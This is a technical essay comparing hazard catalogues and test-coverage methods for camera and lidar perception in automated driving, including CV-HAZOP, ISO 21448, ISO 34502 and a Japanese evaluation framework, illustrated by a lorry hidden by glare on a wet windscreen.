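CV-HAZOP classifies each hazard by where information is first lost. Other catalogues classify hazards by how unusual an image looks, which part of the road scene causes the problem, or what the car does next. The choice of categories affects which hazards people find.

In one hypothetical case, a car is driving west on a motorway after a shower. Low sun shines through the drops on the windscreen, and the camera image does not show a grey lorry ahead. A tester would have to assemble this case from separate rows of the *CV-HAZOP Checklist*. The sun belongs under light sources (rows 45–48), and the closest match for the drops is row 938, on dirt in front of the lens. The lorry's colour, like the coat that matched the wall behind it, has no plain entry.

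### A joint list for cameras and laser scanners

A laser scanner, or lidar, sends out pulses of light and times their echoes:

distance = speed of light × time / 2.

A lidar times the echoes of light pulses to build a three-dimensional point cloud of its surroundings. Lidars and cameras both depend on light, though developers often combine them in the hope that one will work where the other fails. In *Joint Camera and LiDAR Risk Analysis* (2023), Zendel, Huemer and colleagues therefore looked for hazards that affect both.

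The adaptation of CV-HAZOP for laser scanners keeps the original model with two changes. The laser has its own location, the emitter, while lamps and the sun remain under light sources. The receiver, which corresponds to CV-HAZOP's observer, has two new parameters for registration, the step that puts separate measurements into one coordinate system. Local registration combines the points of a single sweep. If the scanner's record of the beam's direction is wrong by 0.1°, a point 100 m away is misplaced by 17 cm. Global registration joins several sweeps using the vehicle's own movement. If the car moves 3 m between two sweeps and the software assumes 2.9 m, a parked lorry appears twice, 10 cm apart.

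Five experts worked through the combinations. They started from the 2017 stereo version of the checklist because stereo vision, like lidar, produces distances. They wrote 136 lidar entries, each linked to a stereo entry. The examples below are from the published excerpt.

| Row | Condition | Stereo camera | Lidar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | A light source is too strong | The lit object is overexposed | The light saturates the sensor and the signal is lost |
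| 476 | An object reflects almost no light | The object has no visible texture or shading | The object returns no signal and is invisible |
| 489 | A retro-reflector sends light straight back to its source | Not applicable | Glare surrounds the object with copies of it |
| 502 | An object is highly transparent | The object is invisible | The lidar measures whatever is behind it |
| 883 | An object is very close | The object is out of focus | The lidar misses it |

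A link between two entries does not always mean that both sensors have the problem, as row 489 shows, so the number of shared hazards is somewhat lower than 136.

### Laboratory tests of the lidar entries

Zendel and colleagues reproduced some of the entries with a low-cost automotive lidar in a dark room. They placed each test object about 2.5 m away, recorded it for 8 seconds and compared the points with those from a plain reference surface. They classed points too far from where the object's surface should be as outliers.

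| Test object | Points, compared with the reference | Outliers | Average distance error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retro-reflectors, head-on | 10% | 12% | 3 mm |
| Glass carafe | 23% | 99% | 1.7 m |
| Empty acrylic stand | 5% | 100% | 1.8 m |
| Acrylic stand holding a sheet of paper | 100% | 0% | 1 mm |
| Very dark paint, head-on | 100% | 91% | 2.2 cm |
| Black spray paint, head-on | 100% | 0% | 2 mm |
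| Black spray paint at 45° | 100% | 53% | 5 mm |
| Reference surface lit by infrared lamps | 100% | 0% | 0 mm |
| Infrared lamps facing the lidar | 57% | 47% | 5 mm |

The glass results match row 502, since the lidar mostly measured the wall behind. The results for dark paint match row 476 less well. In that entry, a very dark object becomes invisible, but the paint returned as many points as the reference surface, and they were only slightly out of place. The short test distance of 2.5 m may explain this. An echo from 100 m is about (100/2.5)² = 1,600 times weaker than one from 2.5 m, so the test is weak evidence of whether a lidar would detect a black lorry far ahead.

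At the wavelength of the lidar's laser, the infrared lamps gave more than four times the laser's power. They had no noticeable effect when they lit the object, but when they faced the lidar they caused gaps in the point cloud, mostly close to the lamps. In the motorway case, the sun is ahead of the car and faces both sensors, so the lidar would be most likely to lose points on a lorry almost in line with the sun.

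### Whether a second sensor helps

The laboratory tests cannot show how often both sensors have trouble at the same time, so Zendel and colleagues used A2D2, a collection of camera and lidar recordings from Audi. They searched about 41,000 frames for three hazards using image classifiers, which selected 3,455. People then examined the point cloud for each selected frame and rated the damage.

| Hazard in the camera image | Frames | False alarms | Lidar unaffected | Slight damage | Strong damage |
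|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overexposure | 2,691 | 1 | 2,462 | 224 | 4 |
| Airborne particles | 639 | 16 | 197 | 245 | 181 |
| Underexposure | 125 | 31 | 42 | 38 | 14 |

Particles in the air degraded the lidar data in 426 of 639 frames, or 67%. Many of these frames showed spray from cars on wet motorways, and their point clouds had gaps where the spray, the road and the vehicles should have appeared. The figure for overexposure was 228 of 2,691 frames, or about 8%.

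People usually justify a second sensor by multiplying the two sensors' failure probabilities. If particles degraded each sensor in 1.5% of the 41,000 frames, independently of the other, both would be degraded together in about 9 frames, but the raters found 426. The camera's rate should instead be multiplied by the lidar's rate *in the frames where the camera has trouble*. In spray, the lidar's rate in those frames is about two thirds, so the lidar is a poor backup there.

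The lidar was unaffected in over 90% of the overexposed frames, but this does not show that it is an excellent backup in glare. A large share of these frames showed a bright sky with the sun out of view, and a lidar gets no echo from the sky in any light, so there was no echo for the brightness to disrupt. To find out whether a lidar would detect a lorry hidden by glare, someone would have to count only the frames in which the overexposed area covers an object.

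The 67% for particles has weaknesses too. The raters did not examine frames without a suspected camera hazard, and Zendel and colleagues note that movement reduces the quality of the point cloud in practically every frame, so some of the damage may not have been caused by spray. Audi had also filtered the point clouds before publication, which may have removed some points that the lidar recorded. However, the raters chose the lower severity when they disagreed, which would tend to lower the figure. A degraded point cloud can still contain enough points to reveal a lorry, so 67% is not the share of cases in which both sensors would miss it.

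Zendel and colleagues conclude that adding a lidar cannot be expected to solve a camera's robustness problems completely. The evidence supports this, and also suggests choosing the second sensor according to which hazards it shares with the first. A lidar emits its own light and can work at night, but spray, glass and very dark surfaces can affect both sensors.

### Corner cases

Researchers on automated driving also collect corner cases, which are unexpected situations that may not have appeared in a system's training. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues, 2021) extends a scheme that the same researchers introduced in 2020. The scheme has five levels with nine classes, and the paper describes 28 example situations, almost as instructions for people who want to record them.

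| Level | Class | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel | Global outlier | The setting sun blinds the camera |
| Pixel | Local outlier | A leaf falls on the windscreen |
| Domain | Domain shift | A system trained in the city drives in the country |
| Object | Single-point anomaly | A bear stands in a residential street |
| Scene | Contextual anomaly | A fallen tree lies on the road |
| Scene | Collective anomaly | A demonstration fills the street |
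| Scenario | Risky scenario | The car overtakes a cyclist |
| Scenario | Novel scenario | The car reaches its first railway crossing, and the gates are open |
| Scenario | Anomalous scenario | A person steps out from behind a parked trailer |

The scheme is meant to help software find such situations in recordings, to select training and test data, or during a drive, to give a warning. Breitenstein and colleagues therefore link each class to detection methods. Reconstruction methods use a neural network to compress an image and rebuild it. A network trained only on normal images usually rebuilds unusual ones badly, so a large difference between the original and the copy suggests a corner case. Prediction methods predict the next frame and compare it with the real one. They suit the scenario level, where the corner case is an unusual sequence of events.

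In the motorway case, the sun is a global outlier and the drops are local outliers. The lorry has no class because lorries are normal on a motorway. A reconstruction method might detect the glare, but its score would not show whether the glare hides an empty road or a lorry.

The levels are ordered by how hard corner cases are to detect in theory, with pixel-level cases the easiest. This order is a poor guide to danger, because a novel scenario is harmless by definition, while glare, at the lowest level, is among the conditions in NHTSA's investigation of Tesla. Glare is not always easy to detect in practice either. A completely white frame is obvious, but a thin veil of scattered sunlight can look much like a bright day. *What Does Really Count* (2023) also questions purely visual measures of how relevant a corner case is. If a person crosses the street in heavy overexposure, for example,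 such a measure does not reflect how critical a missed detection would be.

Heidecker and colleagues extended the scheme to lidar and radar in 2021 and grouped the classes into three layers:

- **Sensor layer:** problems tied to a sensor, such as dead pixels.
- **Content layer:** unusual places, objects and scenes.
- **Temporal layer:** situations that develop over time.

Heidecker and colleagues' table, which *One Ontology to Rule Them All* (2022) reproduces, also changes some of the groups. Breitenstein and colleagues group dead pixels with dirt, because both affect only part of the image, and keep overexposure separate. Heidecker and colleagues group dead pixels with a broken lens, and dirt with overexposure, so the sun and the drops fall into the same group. This roughly separates a damaged camera from a working one in bad conditions, which is more useful for deciding whether to replace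 the camera.

*Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* (2021) includes a fourth layer, the method layer, for cases in which a machine-learning model reaches its limits, for example because its training data was incomplete. Experts can imagine entries for the other three layers without a particular model in mind, but entries in this layer depend on the model. The hidden lorry belongs in the layer for model A if model A misses it because the training images included no wet glass, but not for model B if model B detects it. A team would have to check the layer's entries again after retraining a model.

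*A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) goes further and defines corner cases in relation to the distribution of the training data. It argues that scenario-based corner cases suit software testing better than learned perception. In one common scenario, a pedestrian jumps out from behind a car. Once in view, the pedestrian may look like thousands of others in the training images, so the difficulty is braking in time. A test set full of dramatic scenarios may therefore contain little that is new to the detector. However, only people with access to the training data can apply this definition, which excludes most regulators and outside testers.

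### Triggering conditions in ISO 21448

ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which means the absence of unreasonable risk from a system that works as designed but is not good enough for the situation. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions. ISO 21448 sets out a process in which, according to *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026), clause 7 requires developers to identify and analyse a system's functional gaps and the conditions that trigger them.

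An analysis of the hidden lorry would record three things separately. The functional insufficiency is that the detector cannot find a vehicle with so little contrast. The triggering condition is low sun on wet glass. The hazardous behaviour is that the car keeps its speed. If a car's radar detects the lorry in time, the same sun and wet glass do not lead to hazardous behaviour, so one manufacturer's list of triggering conditions may be wrong for another manufacturer's car.

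Engineers search for triggering conditions in several ways. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes work with fault trees, Bayesian networks and STPA, a method that Nancy Leveson developed at MIT. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) explains that STPA starts from control actions that would be unsafe. One such action here is "the car does not brake when a lorry is ahead". The analysts then look for ways it could happen, so they avoid harmless oddities like CV-HAZOP's Doppler shift. But they will identify the wet windscreen as a cause only if one of them knows how water drops affect sunlight.

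The same 2026 paper argues that AI components need a SOTIF analysis even when they are rated "QM", meaning that ordinary quality management is enough under ISO 26262. That rating concerns malfunctions, but the detector in the lorry example misses the lorry without malfunctioning.

A catalogue can also classify failures by the error and leave the cause open. *Safety of the Intended Functionality Validation for Automated Driving Systems* distinguishes generic performance insufficiencies, which describe an effect on perception, from those of a particular sensor technology. "Object not detected" would be generic, and "camera pixels saturated" would be specific to cameras. A tester can inject a generic error directly. Suppose a car is closing on a lorry at 10 m/s, and the tester deletes the lorry from the list of detected objects for 2 seconds. The gap shrinks by 20 m in that time. The car may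 still have time to brake if the gap was 60 m to begin with, but probably not if it was 25 m. The tester can thus measure how long a loss the car can tolerate without having to simulate glare, but the test does not establish whether low sun ever causes a loss that long.

*Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) tests a lidar detector against a performance target under one triggering condition at a time. It cautions that a result applies to the detector alone, because tracking, sensor fusion and motion planning come between the detector and a hazardous behaviour. For example, a tracker may keep tracking a lorry through a few frames in which the detector misses it.

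With this method, longer lists also require more test data if a single detection threshold has to serve several conditions. The threshold must pass a test in each condition, and the permitted error probability is divided equally among the tests. If the total is 5%, a list of 5 conditions allows 1% for each and a list of 50 allows 0.1%. Splitting "rain" into ten kinds of rain therefore makes every test stricter.

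### The Japanese framework and ISO 34502

The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0* (2026) contains a detailed catalogue of "perception disturbances". One reason for the framework is the distance that test drives would have to cover. It cites an estimate that proving an automated system safe at 95% confidence would take about 11 billion miles, and the makers would have to drive that distance again after each change to the system.

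The catalogue sorts causes by where they are in relation to the sensor:

- **Vehicle and sensor:** the car itself, the sensor, and the surface in front of the sensor.
- **Surroundings:** fixed structures such as the road surface, the space in between, and other moving objects.
- **Object to be recognised:** lanes, traffic information, obstacles on the road, and road users.

Cameras, lidar and radar have separate matrices. The rows list causes, and the columns list the ways perception goes wrong, from refraction in the optics to losing track of an object. Marks in the cells grade the effect as small, medium or large.

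The motorway case matches at least three rows of the matrix: backlight from a late-afternoon sun (medium effect), drops that refract light on the windscreen (large) and the base colour of another vehicle (medium). The matrix also has rows for backgrounds that resemble the target, which CV-HAZOP lacks, as well as two rows for wipers and one for reflections of the dashboard in the windscreen. It includes new tyres because they change the camera's height above the road. Most of these entries are easy to think of for a car, but someone listing hazards for vision in general could easily miss them.

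Comparing the matrices helps with the choice of a second sensor:

| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sun | Medium | Large | No mark |
| Fog | Large | Large | Small |
| Water on the sensor's front surface | Medium or large | Large | Large |

By these grades, radar complements a camera better in sun and fog, though a wet car can impair all three sensors. Manhole covers and metal joints in the road are also graded as having a large effect on radar. The grades are coarse and are not measured error rates, so they cannot settle Tesla's argument that ordinary radar adds more noise than signal.

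To limit the number of tests, the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association treats causes with marks in the same column as interchangeable because they share a physical mechanism. Testers choose one or more of these causes, which must be at least as severe as the conditions in which the car is meant to operate. For example, mud and bird droppings both block part of the image, so testers could use either. This is reasonable for the optics, but less so for a trained model. A model trained on thousands of images with mud on the lens and none with bird droppings may ignore a brown patch but detect a white one as an object.

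Testers can add several disturbances at once, such as sun and water drops, to a traffic situation like a lorry braking ahead. Such combinations are harder to find with CV-HAZOP, which changes one parameter at a time. The car passes if it avoids a collision at least as well as a competent and careful human driver would, even if the camera fails.

The framework covers only events that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. Test ranges can come from regulations or weather statistics. For example, if the authorities close a road when visibility falls below 50 m, thicker fog is outside the test range. A car could still encounter thicker fog before the authorities close the road.

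ISO's *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2022), known as ISO 34502, takes a similar approach for motorways and other limited-access roads. Its annexes, which are guidance rather than requirements, cover scenarios related to traffic, perception and vehicle control, matching the three types of disturbance in the Japanese framework. The association published the first edition of its framework two years before the ISO standard and says it wants to support international standards, so the ISO text probably draws on the Japanese one.

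ISO 34502 defines a risk factor as a condition that makes harm more likely or more severe, and a critical scenario as one that contains at least one risk factor. The low sun therefore makes the scenario critical even if the car copes with it. The scenario is hazardous if harm occurs unless someone or something other than the automated system prevents it, as when the lorry's driver swerves away. The standard does not cover misuse or the interface between car and driver, so it would not help with a question like the colour of Tesla's warning.

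### Other machines and lists from language models

The Japanese catalogue does not transfer easily to other industries, because many of its rows concern lanes, traffic lights and road signs. A drone in a mine encounters none of these, but it does face darkness, dust and glare from its own lamps. Proma, Hodge and Alexander analysed the safety of such a drone using situation coverage, which measures how many of the relevant situations the tests include. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (2025), which cites their work, applies the same idea to vision systems. CV-HAZOP names no industry, so it is a better starting point for a mine than a road catalogue, but a team would still have to add entries for the drone's own equipment.

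Researchers have also tried to produce hazard lists with language models. One study used GPT-4 to assist in a HAZOP of robots that work alongside people. *SAFARI* (2026), which cites that study, is a benchmark for hazard analysis and risk assessment assisted by language models.

If a benchmark scores a model's hazard list against the hazards that experts found, the model loses points for a real hazard that the experts missed. Yet finding such hazards would be the main reason to use a model. It would be fairer for experts to judge each extra entry on its merits.

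A second team could test how far CV-HAZOP depends on its authors by writing its own list. A language model is also a doubtful substitute for that team, because the checklist has been public for years and the model may have been trained on it. If so, agreement between the two lists would be weak evidence that either is complete.

*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* uses simulation as the check. A language model writes a scenario, and the scenario counts as a triggering condition only if running it exposes a functional gap that breaks a safety limit. In the paper's notation, this is

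g(AS) < 0 at some time between 0 and T,

where AS is the autonomous system and T is the end of the run. For example, g could be the distance to the nearest person minus half a metre. It would be negative whenever the system came closer than that.

This removes scenarios that sound dangerous but cause no trouble, but it doesn't show that the named condition caused the failure. Suppose a system breaks its safety limit in 20% of ordinary runs. If the model writes 100 scenarios whose only new feature is a harmless change, such as a different wall colour, about 20 of them will be wrongly counted as triggering conditions. Running the same layout again without the new feature would expose most of these errors.

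The simulation also limits what the check can confirm, because it describes the surroundings as objects at discrete positions, not as rendered images. This works for narrow passages, clutter and objects that block the view. But low sun on wet glass changes the image without moving any object, so the check would probably reject it as a hazard even if it is dangerous on a real road.

### The hidden lorry in each scheme

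| Scheme | Where the case belongs | Easy to find | Easy to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV-HAZOP | Light sources (rows 45–48) and optomechanics (row 938) | Unusual physical causes | Combinations, and objects that match their background |
| Camera and lidar HAZOP | Row 125, for both sensors | Hazards that a lidar shares with a camera | Hazards peculiar to lidar, because the experts started from stereo entries |
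| Corner-case levels of Breitenstein and colleagues | Global outlier (sun) and local outlier (drops) | Recordings that look unusual | An ordinary lorry that has almost disappeared |
| Layers of Heidecker and colleagues, with the method layer | Sensor layer, and the method layer if the model fails | Whether the camera is damaged, and the limits of one model | How dangerous the failure is |
| ISO 21448 | Triggering condition, if the car keeps its speed | Conditions that matter for one particular car | Conditions that nobody on the team knows about |
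| ISO 34502 | Critical scenario related to perception | Conditions that raise the risk on motorways | Misuse, and warnings that the driver does not notice |
| Japanese framework | Backlight, water on the windscreen and vehicle colour | Car parts, road objects and combined disturbances | Differences between causes that count as interchangeable |

The number of entries in a scheme is a poor measure of how thorough it is. All 28 examples from Breitenstein and colleagues fit into nine classes, while the 1,470 rows of CV-HAZOP contain many near-repetitions. A broad class is quick to assign but gives a tester little guidance. "Global outlier" could mean low sun, headlights or the end of a tunnel, and each needs a different test.

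This also makes it hard to convert labels from one scheme to another. A team that has labelled 10,000 images as global or local outliers would have to look at the images again to work out which CV-HAZOP rows it has covered. If each label also records the physical cause, the object affected and what the system did, the team can later sort the images under any of these schemes.

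## Choosing test cases from the checklist and measuring coverage

No system needs all 1,470 entries in the CV-HAZOP checklist. Fog, for example, is irrelevant to a camera that inspects bottles in a factory. Testers therefore first specialise the list by keeping only the entries that matter for one task and one environment, then rewriting them so that people can search for matching images.

### Specialising the list

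The procedure that Zendel and colleagues outlined in 2015, with the changes that Zendel and colleagues made in 2017, has five steps:

1. State the task and the operating environment.
2. Discard the entries that do not apply.
3. Rewrite each remaining entry as a precise description of what an image must show.
4. Merge entries that now describe the same image.
5. Revise the list after analysts have used it once.

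If the description of the environment is only "works outdoors", one analyst may keep the entries on snow and another may discard them. A hazard can also occur in the environment without affecting the task. For example, a parked car can hide a pedestrian's legs on any street, but this does not matter to software that only reads traffic lights.

The test case descriptions need revision because some misunderstandings appear only when people search for images. For example, if one analyst accepts any visible haze as fog and another expects it to hide distant objects, the description needs to specify how thick the fog must be.

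Zendel, Honauer and colleagues (2017) published a full specialised list for stereo vision in *Supplemental Material*, with the general hazard beside each new description.

| Row | General hazard | What the stereo images must show |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | Only things close to the light source are bright enough | A small well-lit area, with light that fades rapidly around it |
| 183 | Lower contrast than expected causes wrong matches | Fog or haze that reduces visibility with distance |
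| 502 | The software does not recognise a transparent object | A large, empty, transparent object with the scenery clearly visible behind it |
| 1120 | Overexposure | One image largely overexposed, while the other still has plenty of detail |

Rewriting a checklist entry can also change the hazard it describes. Row 63 originally described a light source that moves too fast to light anything properly. The stereo version requires a long, thin light source, such as a neon tube, that overexposes part of the image. A tube may look like the streak of a moving lamp, but it produces too much light instead of too little. A dataset with a neon tube would count as covering row 63 without testing the original hazard, so the record should keep both wordings.

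Mistakes in discarding entries are harder to notice than mistakes in keeping them, because nobody will look for a discarded entry again. Keeping an irrelevant entry only wastes some time looking for an image. Writing down the reason for discarding an entry helps reviewers correct mistakes later. For example, a team might discard condensation because its robot works only in heated warehouses. If the company later sells the robot to cold stores, a reviewer can find that reason and restore the entry.

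Teams can save work by starting from an existing list for a similar task, as Zendel and colleagues suggest, but they then inherit its omissions.

### Positive, border and negative cases

Testers also have to decide what the software should do in each case. In 2017, Zendel and colleagues adopted three categories from ordinary software testing:

- A **positive test case** is a normal situation that should cause no problem.
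- A **border case** is at the edge of what the specification covers, and the software should still give a meaningful result.
- A **negative test case** is an input the software cannot be expected to handle. The right response is to report that it cannot, for example by marking part of its output as invalid.

The category depends on the system. Heavy snow is a negative case for a car approved by its maker only for dry weather, and at most a border case for a snowplough. Developers can therefore easily avoid a difficult requirement by calling a case negative and accepting a warning instead of a detection. Some of the classifications in the stereo list are questionable in this way. It treats rolling-shutter distortion as a negative case, although many ordinary cameras produce it. It also treats dirt on one lens as negative (row 916), but similar amounts of dirt on both lenses as a border case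 (row 926).

A program that answered "I cannot see" to every image would pass every negative test, so a test set needs positive cases as well.

### A test specification for fog

Suppose a car must detect pedestrians by day at speeds up to 50 km/h. If automatic braking starts after half a second and slows the car by 8 m/s every second, the car stops in about 19 m. The software should therefore detect a pedestrian at 25 m, which leaves a margin of about 6 m.

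Row 183 of the general list describes a medium that is thicker than expected. A tester could turn that row into the following specification for this car.

In this test case, an adult in a dark coat stands on the road 25 m ahead, in daylight and uniform fog. The lens is clean and the road is dry so that no other hazard affects the result.

**Severity levels.** The contrast figures come from the fog equation. As before, the coat and road have pixel values of 40 and 80 in clear air.

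| Visibility | Contrast left at 25 m | Difference between coat and road | Category | Expected output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 100% | 40 | Positive | Pedestrian |
| 200 m | 69% | 28 | Positive | Pedestrian |
| 100 m | 47% | 19 | Border | Pedestrian |
| 50 m | 22% | 9 | Border | Pedestrian, with or without a warning |
| 25 m | 5% | 2 | Negative | Warning that visibility is degraded |

To pass, the software must detect the pedestrian in all 300 independent images at each of the first four levels. A detection counts if the area shared by the software's box and the ground-truth box is at least half of the area the two cover together. At the last level, the software must give a warning in all 300 images. It may give a false warning in no more than 3 of the 300 clear images.

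The clear-air images are a control. If the software misses the pedestrian in those too, fog is not the explanation. The levels also help show where the software stops working. If it passes at 100 m and fails at 50 m, the maker can improve the model or make the car slow down in thicker fog. Zendel and colleagues recommended such series of increasing difficulty in 2017, but they needed only one image per entry in their own study.

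### Coverage in the 2015 study

Hazard coverage is the share of relevant entries for which a dataset contains at least one example:

coverage = relevant entries found in the dataset / all relevant entries.

Zendel and colleagues first calculated the numbers needed for this in 2015, for stereo vision indoors and on roads, including in snow, fog and rain. They simplified the task by using greyscale images, assuming perfectly synchronised cameras and ignoring earlier frames. Six experts, some of them new to CV-HAZOP, sorted the 947 entries:

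- 289 were relevant.
- 552 did not apply.
- 106 were undecidable, because the images alone did not contain enough information to check them.

The experts made about a fifth of the relevant entries more specific. They then searched three datasets: KITTI's street scenes and two editions of Middlebury, a collection of indoor scenes that researchers arranged for testing stereo algorithms.

| Dataset | Image pairs | Hazards found | Coverage | Hazards per pair |
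|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middlebury 2006 | 26 | 34 | 12% | 1.3 |
| Middlebury 2014 | 23 | 57 | 20% | 2.5 |
| KITTI | 194 | 76 | 26% | 0.4 |

KITTI had the highest coverage, which Zendel and colleagues attribute to its size and its uncontrolled outdoor setting. But Middlebury 2014 covered three quarters as many hazards with about an eighth of the images. Adding images that show the same situations again is therefore an inefficient way to increase coverage. Most of the hazards in the three datasets concerned overexposure, underexposure, lack of texture or hidden objects.

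The 106 undecidable entries make the percentages less certain. If all of them were relevant, KITTI's coverage could be anywhere from 19% (76 of 395), if it contained none of them, to 46% (182 of 395), if it contained them all.

*Testing robustness of Computer Vision* (Murschitz, 2018) also lists combining datasets as a use of the checklist. Together, the three datasets cover at least 76 hazards (26%), if everything in Middlebury also occurs in KITTI, and at most 167 (58%), if the datasets have no hazards in common. The published totals do not narrow this range, so a team that plans to combine datasets should record which entries it found in each.

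The experts looked for only one example of each hazard in each dataset. They marked 62 of KITTI's 194 pairs, but the other 132 may contain further examples.

### The 2017 survey

Two years later, Zendel and colleagues surveyed 28 stereo datasets from the previous two decades. The smallest had two image pairs and the largest had more than 100,000. Ten had no images with ground truth, according to the survey's table.

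For the detailed search, Zendel and colleagues considered only public datasets with ground truth and at least ten test images. They chose Middlebury, KITTI, Sintel (scenes from an animated film), HCI Training (difficult road scenes) and Freiburg (computer-generated road and film scenes). They left out the part of Freiburg with randomly flying objects, which was too chaotic to analyse in a reasonable time, and two very large datasets that had appeared too recently. A few others in the table also seem to meet the criteria, such as Tsukuba, which has 1,800 computer-generated images, but Zendel and colleagues do not explain their absence.

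The team started from about 750 general entries, because it had excluded most hazards that involve time. It quickly reduced these to 350, then discussed and rewrote them, which left 117. The environment was again indoor scenes and roads, which Zendel and colleagues chose with the datasets in mind. This choice probably made the coverage higher than it would have been for a real product.

An image counted only if the hazard affected a large enough area, for example 1/64 of the picture, and that area had valid ground truth. The analysts preferred images with a single hazard. If none existed, they chose the image with the strongest effect.

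In a KITTI image of 1242 by 375 pixels, 1/64 of the area is about 7,300 pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a pedestrian 25 m away covers about 1,360 pixels (68 by 20). A patch of glare could hide that person and still fall below the limit. The limit is sensible for measuring the average error of a depth map, but a team testing pedestrian detection would need a smaller one.

At least two people analysed each dataset. The results below include the disputed examples from the supplement. The team rejected these examples because the area was too small, ground truth was missing or the experts disagreed.

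| Dataset | Accepted entries | Coverage of the 117 entries | Disputed examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freiburg | 16 | 14% | 7 |
| HCI Training | 16 | 14% | 30 |
| Sintel | 16 | 14% | 5 |
| KITTI | 14 | 12% | 12 |
| Middlebury | 14 | 12% | 11 |

The five datasets had 76 finds in total, but many were the same hazard in different datasets. Together, they covered 48 different entries, or 41%.

The team rejected 65 of 141 examples, almost half, so coverage depends heavily on how strict the analysts are. KITTI's coverage figures for 2015 and 2017 are not comparable because the lists and the rules changed between the two studies. Coverage fell from 26% to 12%, even though the later study searched two KITTI collections instead of one.

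Merging duplicate entries can also change measured coverage. Suppose a dataset covers 5 of a checklist's 10 entries, or 50%, and 4 of those 5 are versions of overexposure. If the analysts merge the four versions into one, the same images cover 2 of 7 entries, or 29%.

A single percentage also conceals where the gaps are. Sorting the accepted entries in the supplement by Zendel and colleagues by location gives the following picture. (The supplement contains 47 different accepted entries, one fewer than the paper's total.)

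| Location | Entries on the stereo list | Found in any dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Light sources | 19 | 12 |
| Medium | 10 | 3 |
| Object | 25 | 12 |
| Objects | 29 | 11 |
| Observer optomechanics | 25 | 9 |
| Observer electronics | 9 | 0 |
| Algorithm | 0 | 0 |

None of the five datasets had an accepted example of a hazard in the camera's electronics. This is understandable, because people who publish a dataset usually try to record good images and may remove bad ones.

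### Missing test cases

Zendel and colleagues found no example for 50 of the 117 entries. They published 32 of these as suggestions for new datasets, half border cases and half negative cases.

| Category | Row | Missing case |
|---|---|---|
| Border | 310 | Two objects of different sizes look identical because one is further away |
| Border | 754 | A rainbow appears in mist |
| Border | 926 | Both lenses are dirty, in different places |
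| Negative | 245 | A cloud of pollen or small leaves hides the scene |
| Negative | 719 | The camera is between two parallel mirrors |
| Negative | 790 | Both cameras supply the same image |
| Negative | 921 | A crack runs through the centre of the lens |
| Negative | 1261 | One camera supplies a negative image |

Some rows take much more effort to test than others. For row 790, a tester only has to feed one image into both inputs, whereas row 719 needs two large mirrors or a computer-generated scene. Moustafa, Bieshaar and colleagues propose filling gaps in driving datasets with synthetic images chosen based on the system's requirements, because collecting real images depends on chance and can be dangerous.

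The list of missing cases is based on five datasets from 2017 or earlier, so a team that uses newer data would have to repeat the search.

### The argument from coverage to safety

Zendel and colleagues use coverage to compare datasets and find gaps, not as proof that a system is safe. A manufacturer might still be tempted to argue that its test data covers every relevant entry, its model passed every test, and the system is therefore safe. That argument needs four premises:

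1. The list contains every relevant hazard.
2. One example is enough to represent an entry.
3. Hazards act separately.
4. A model that passes the tests will also work in operation.

### Whether the list is complete

The general checklist has known gaps, such as a pedestrian whose coat matches the wall behind, and specialising the checklist can add more. For example, the 2017 stereo list has no entries for the algorithm, so a dataset could reach 100% coverage of it without testing what happens when the software starts with data from its previous run.

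In *Deep Nets*, Yuille and Liu (2018) argue more generally that, for most visual tasks, it is very hard to identify a small number of hazards that testers can isolate. They regard stereo vision as a favourable case because researchers have isolated a few factors that make it fail, such as shiny surfaces and missing texture.

Yuille and Liu give the example of a photograph of a monkey in a jungle, into which researchers had inserted a guitar. A neural network identified the monkey as a person and the guitar as a bird. Yuille and Liu suggest that the network had learned that people are more likely than monkeys to carry guitars, and that birds are more likely than guitars to be in a jungle. Nothing was wrong with the light, the air or the camera. The checklist's parameters for several objects include their positions and shadows, but not whether the objects usually appear together.

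Engineers usually deal with gaps in a checklist by adding to it, as Zendel and colleagues planned to do. If engineers record each incident, they can estimate how often new incidents will involve hazards they have not yet recorded. Suppose they have sorted 200 incidents by hazard, and 20 of the hazards have occurred only once. By the Good-Turing method, the chance that the next incident involves an unrecorded hazard is about 20/200, or 10%. Some of those hazards may already be on the checklist, so the chance that the next incident involves a hazard missing from both the incident records and the checklist is probably lower.

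This estimate assumes that the conditions of use stay the same and that engineers learn about the failures. A car that fails to detect someone but happens not to hit them may leave no record. Even a crash can be hard to classify, as Tesla's reply to NHTSA about the limits of its data and labels showed. Updating the list from incidents also means that the first failure of each kind happens outside the test laboratory.

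### Whether one example is enough

Yuille and Liu also describe an experiment in which a detector called Faster R-CNN had to find a sofa in a computer-generated room. From one side, its average precision was a perfect 1.0 with the camera raised by 30°, but only 0.1 at 60°. A tester who needed one image for "unusual viewpoint" could have chosen either angle.

Statistics explain why a single pass is such weak evidence. If a model fails on a share p of all images with a given hazard, the chance that it gets through n independent images without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still consistent with no failures, at 95% confidence, is the p for which this chance is 5%:

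p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n if n is large.

| Images without a failure | Upper limit of the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

One passed image therefore rules out only very high failure rates. To lower the limit on the failure rate to 1% for each of the 289 hazards from 2015, a team would need 300 images per hazard, or 86,700 in total. With five levels of severity for every hazard, as in the fog specification, it would need 433,500.

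The images must also be independent. Three hundred frames from a ten-second video of one foggy street are closer to one test than to 300. Even with independent images, the limit applies only to the kind of fog, street and camera the team sampled.

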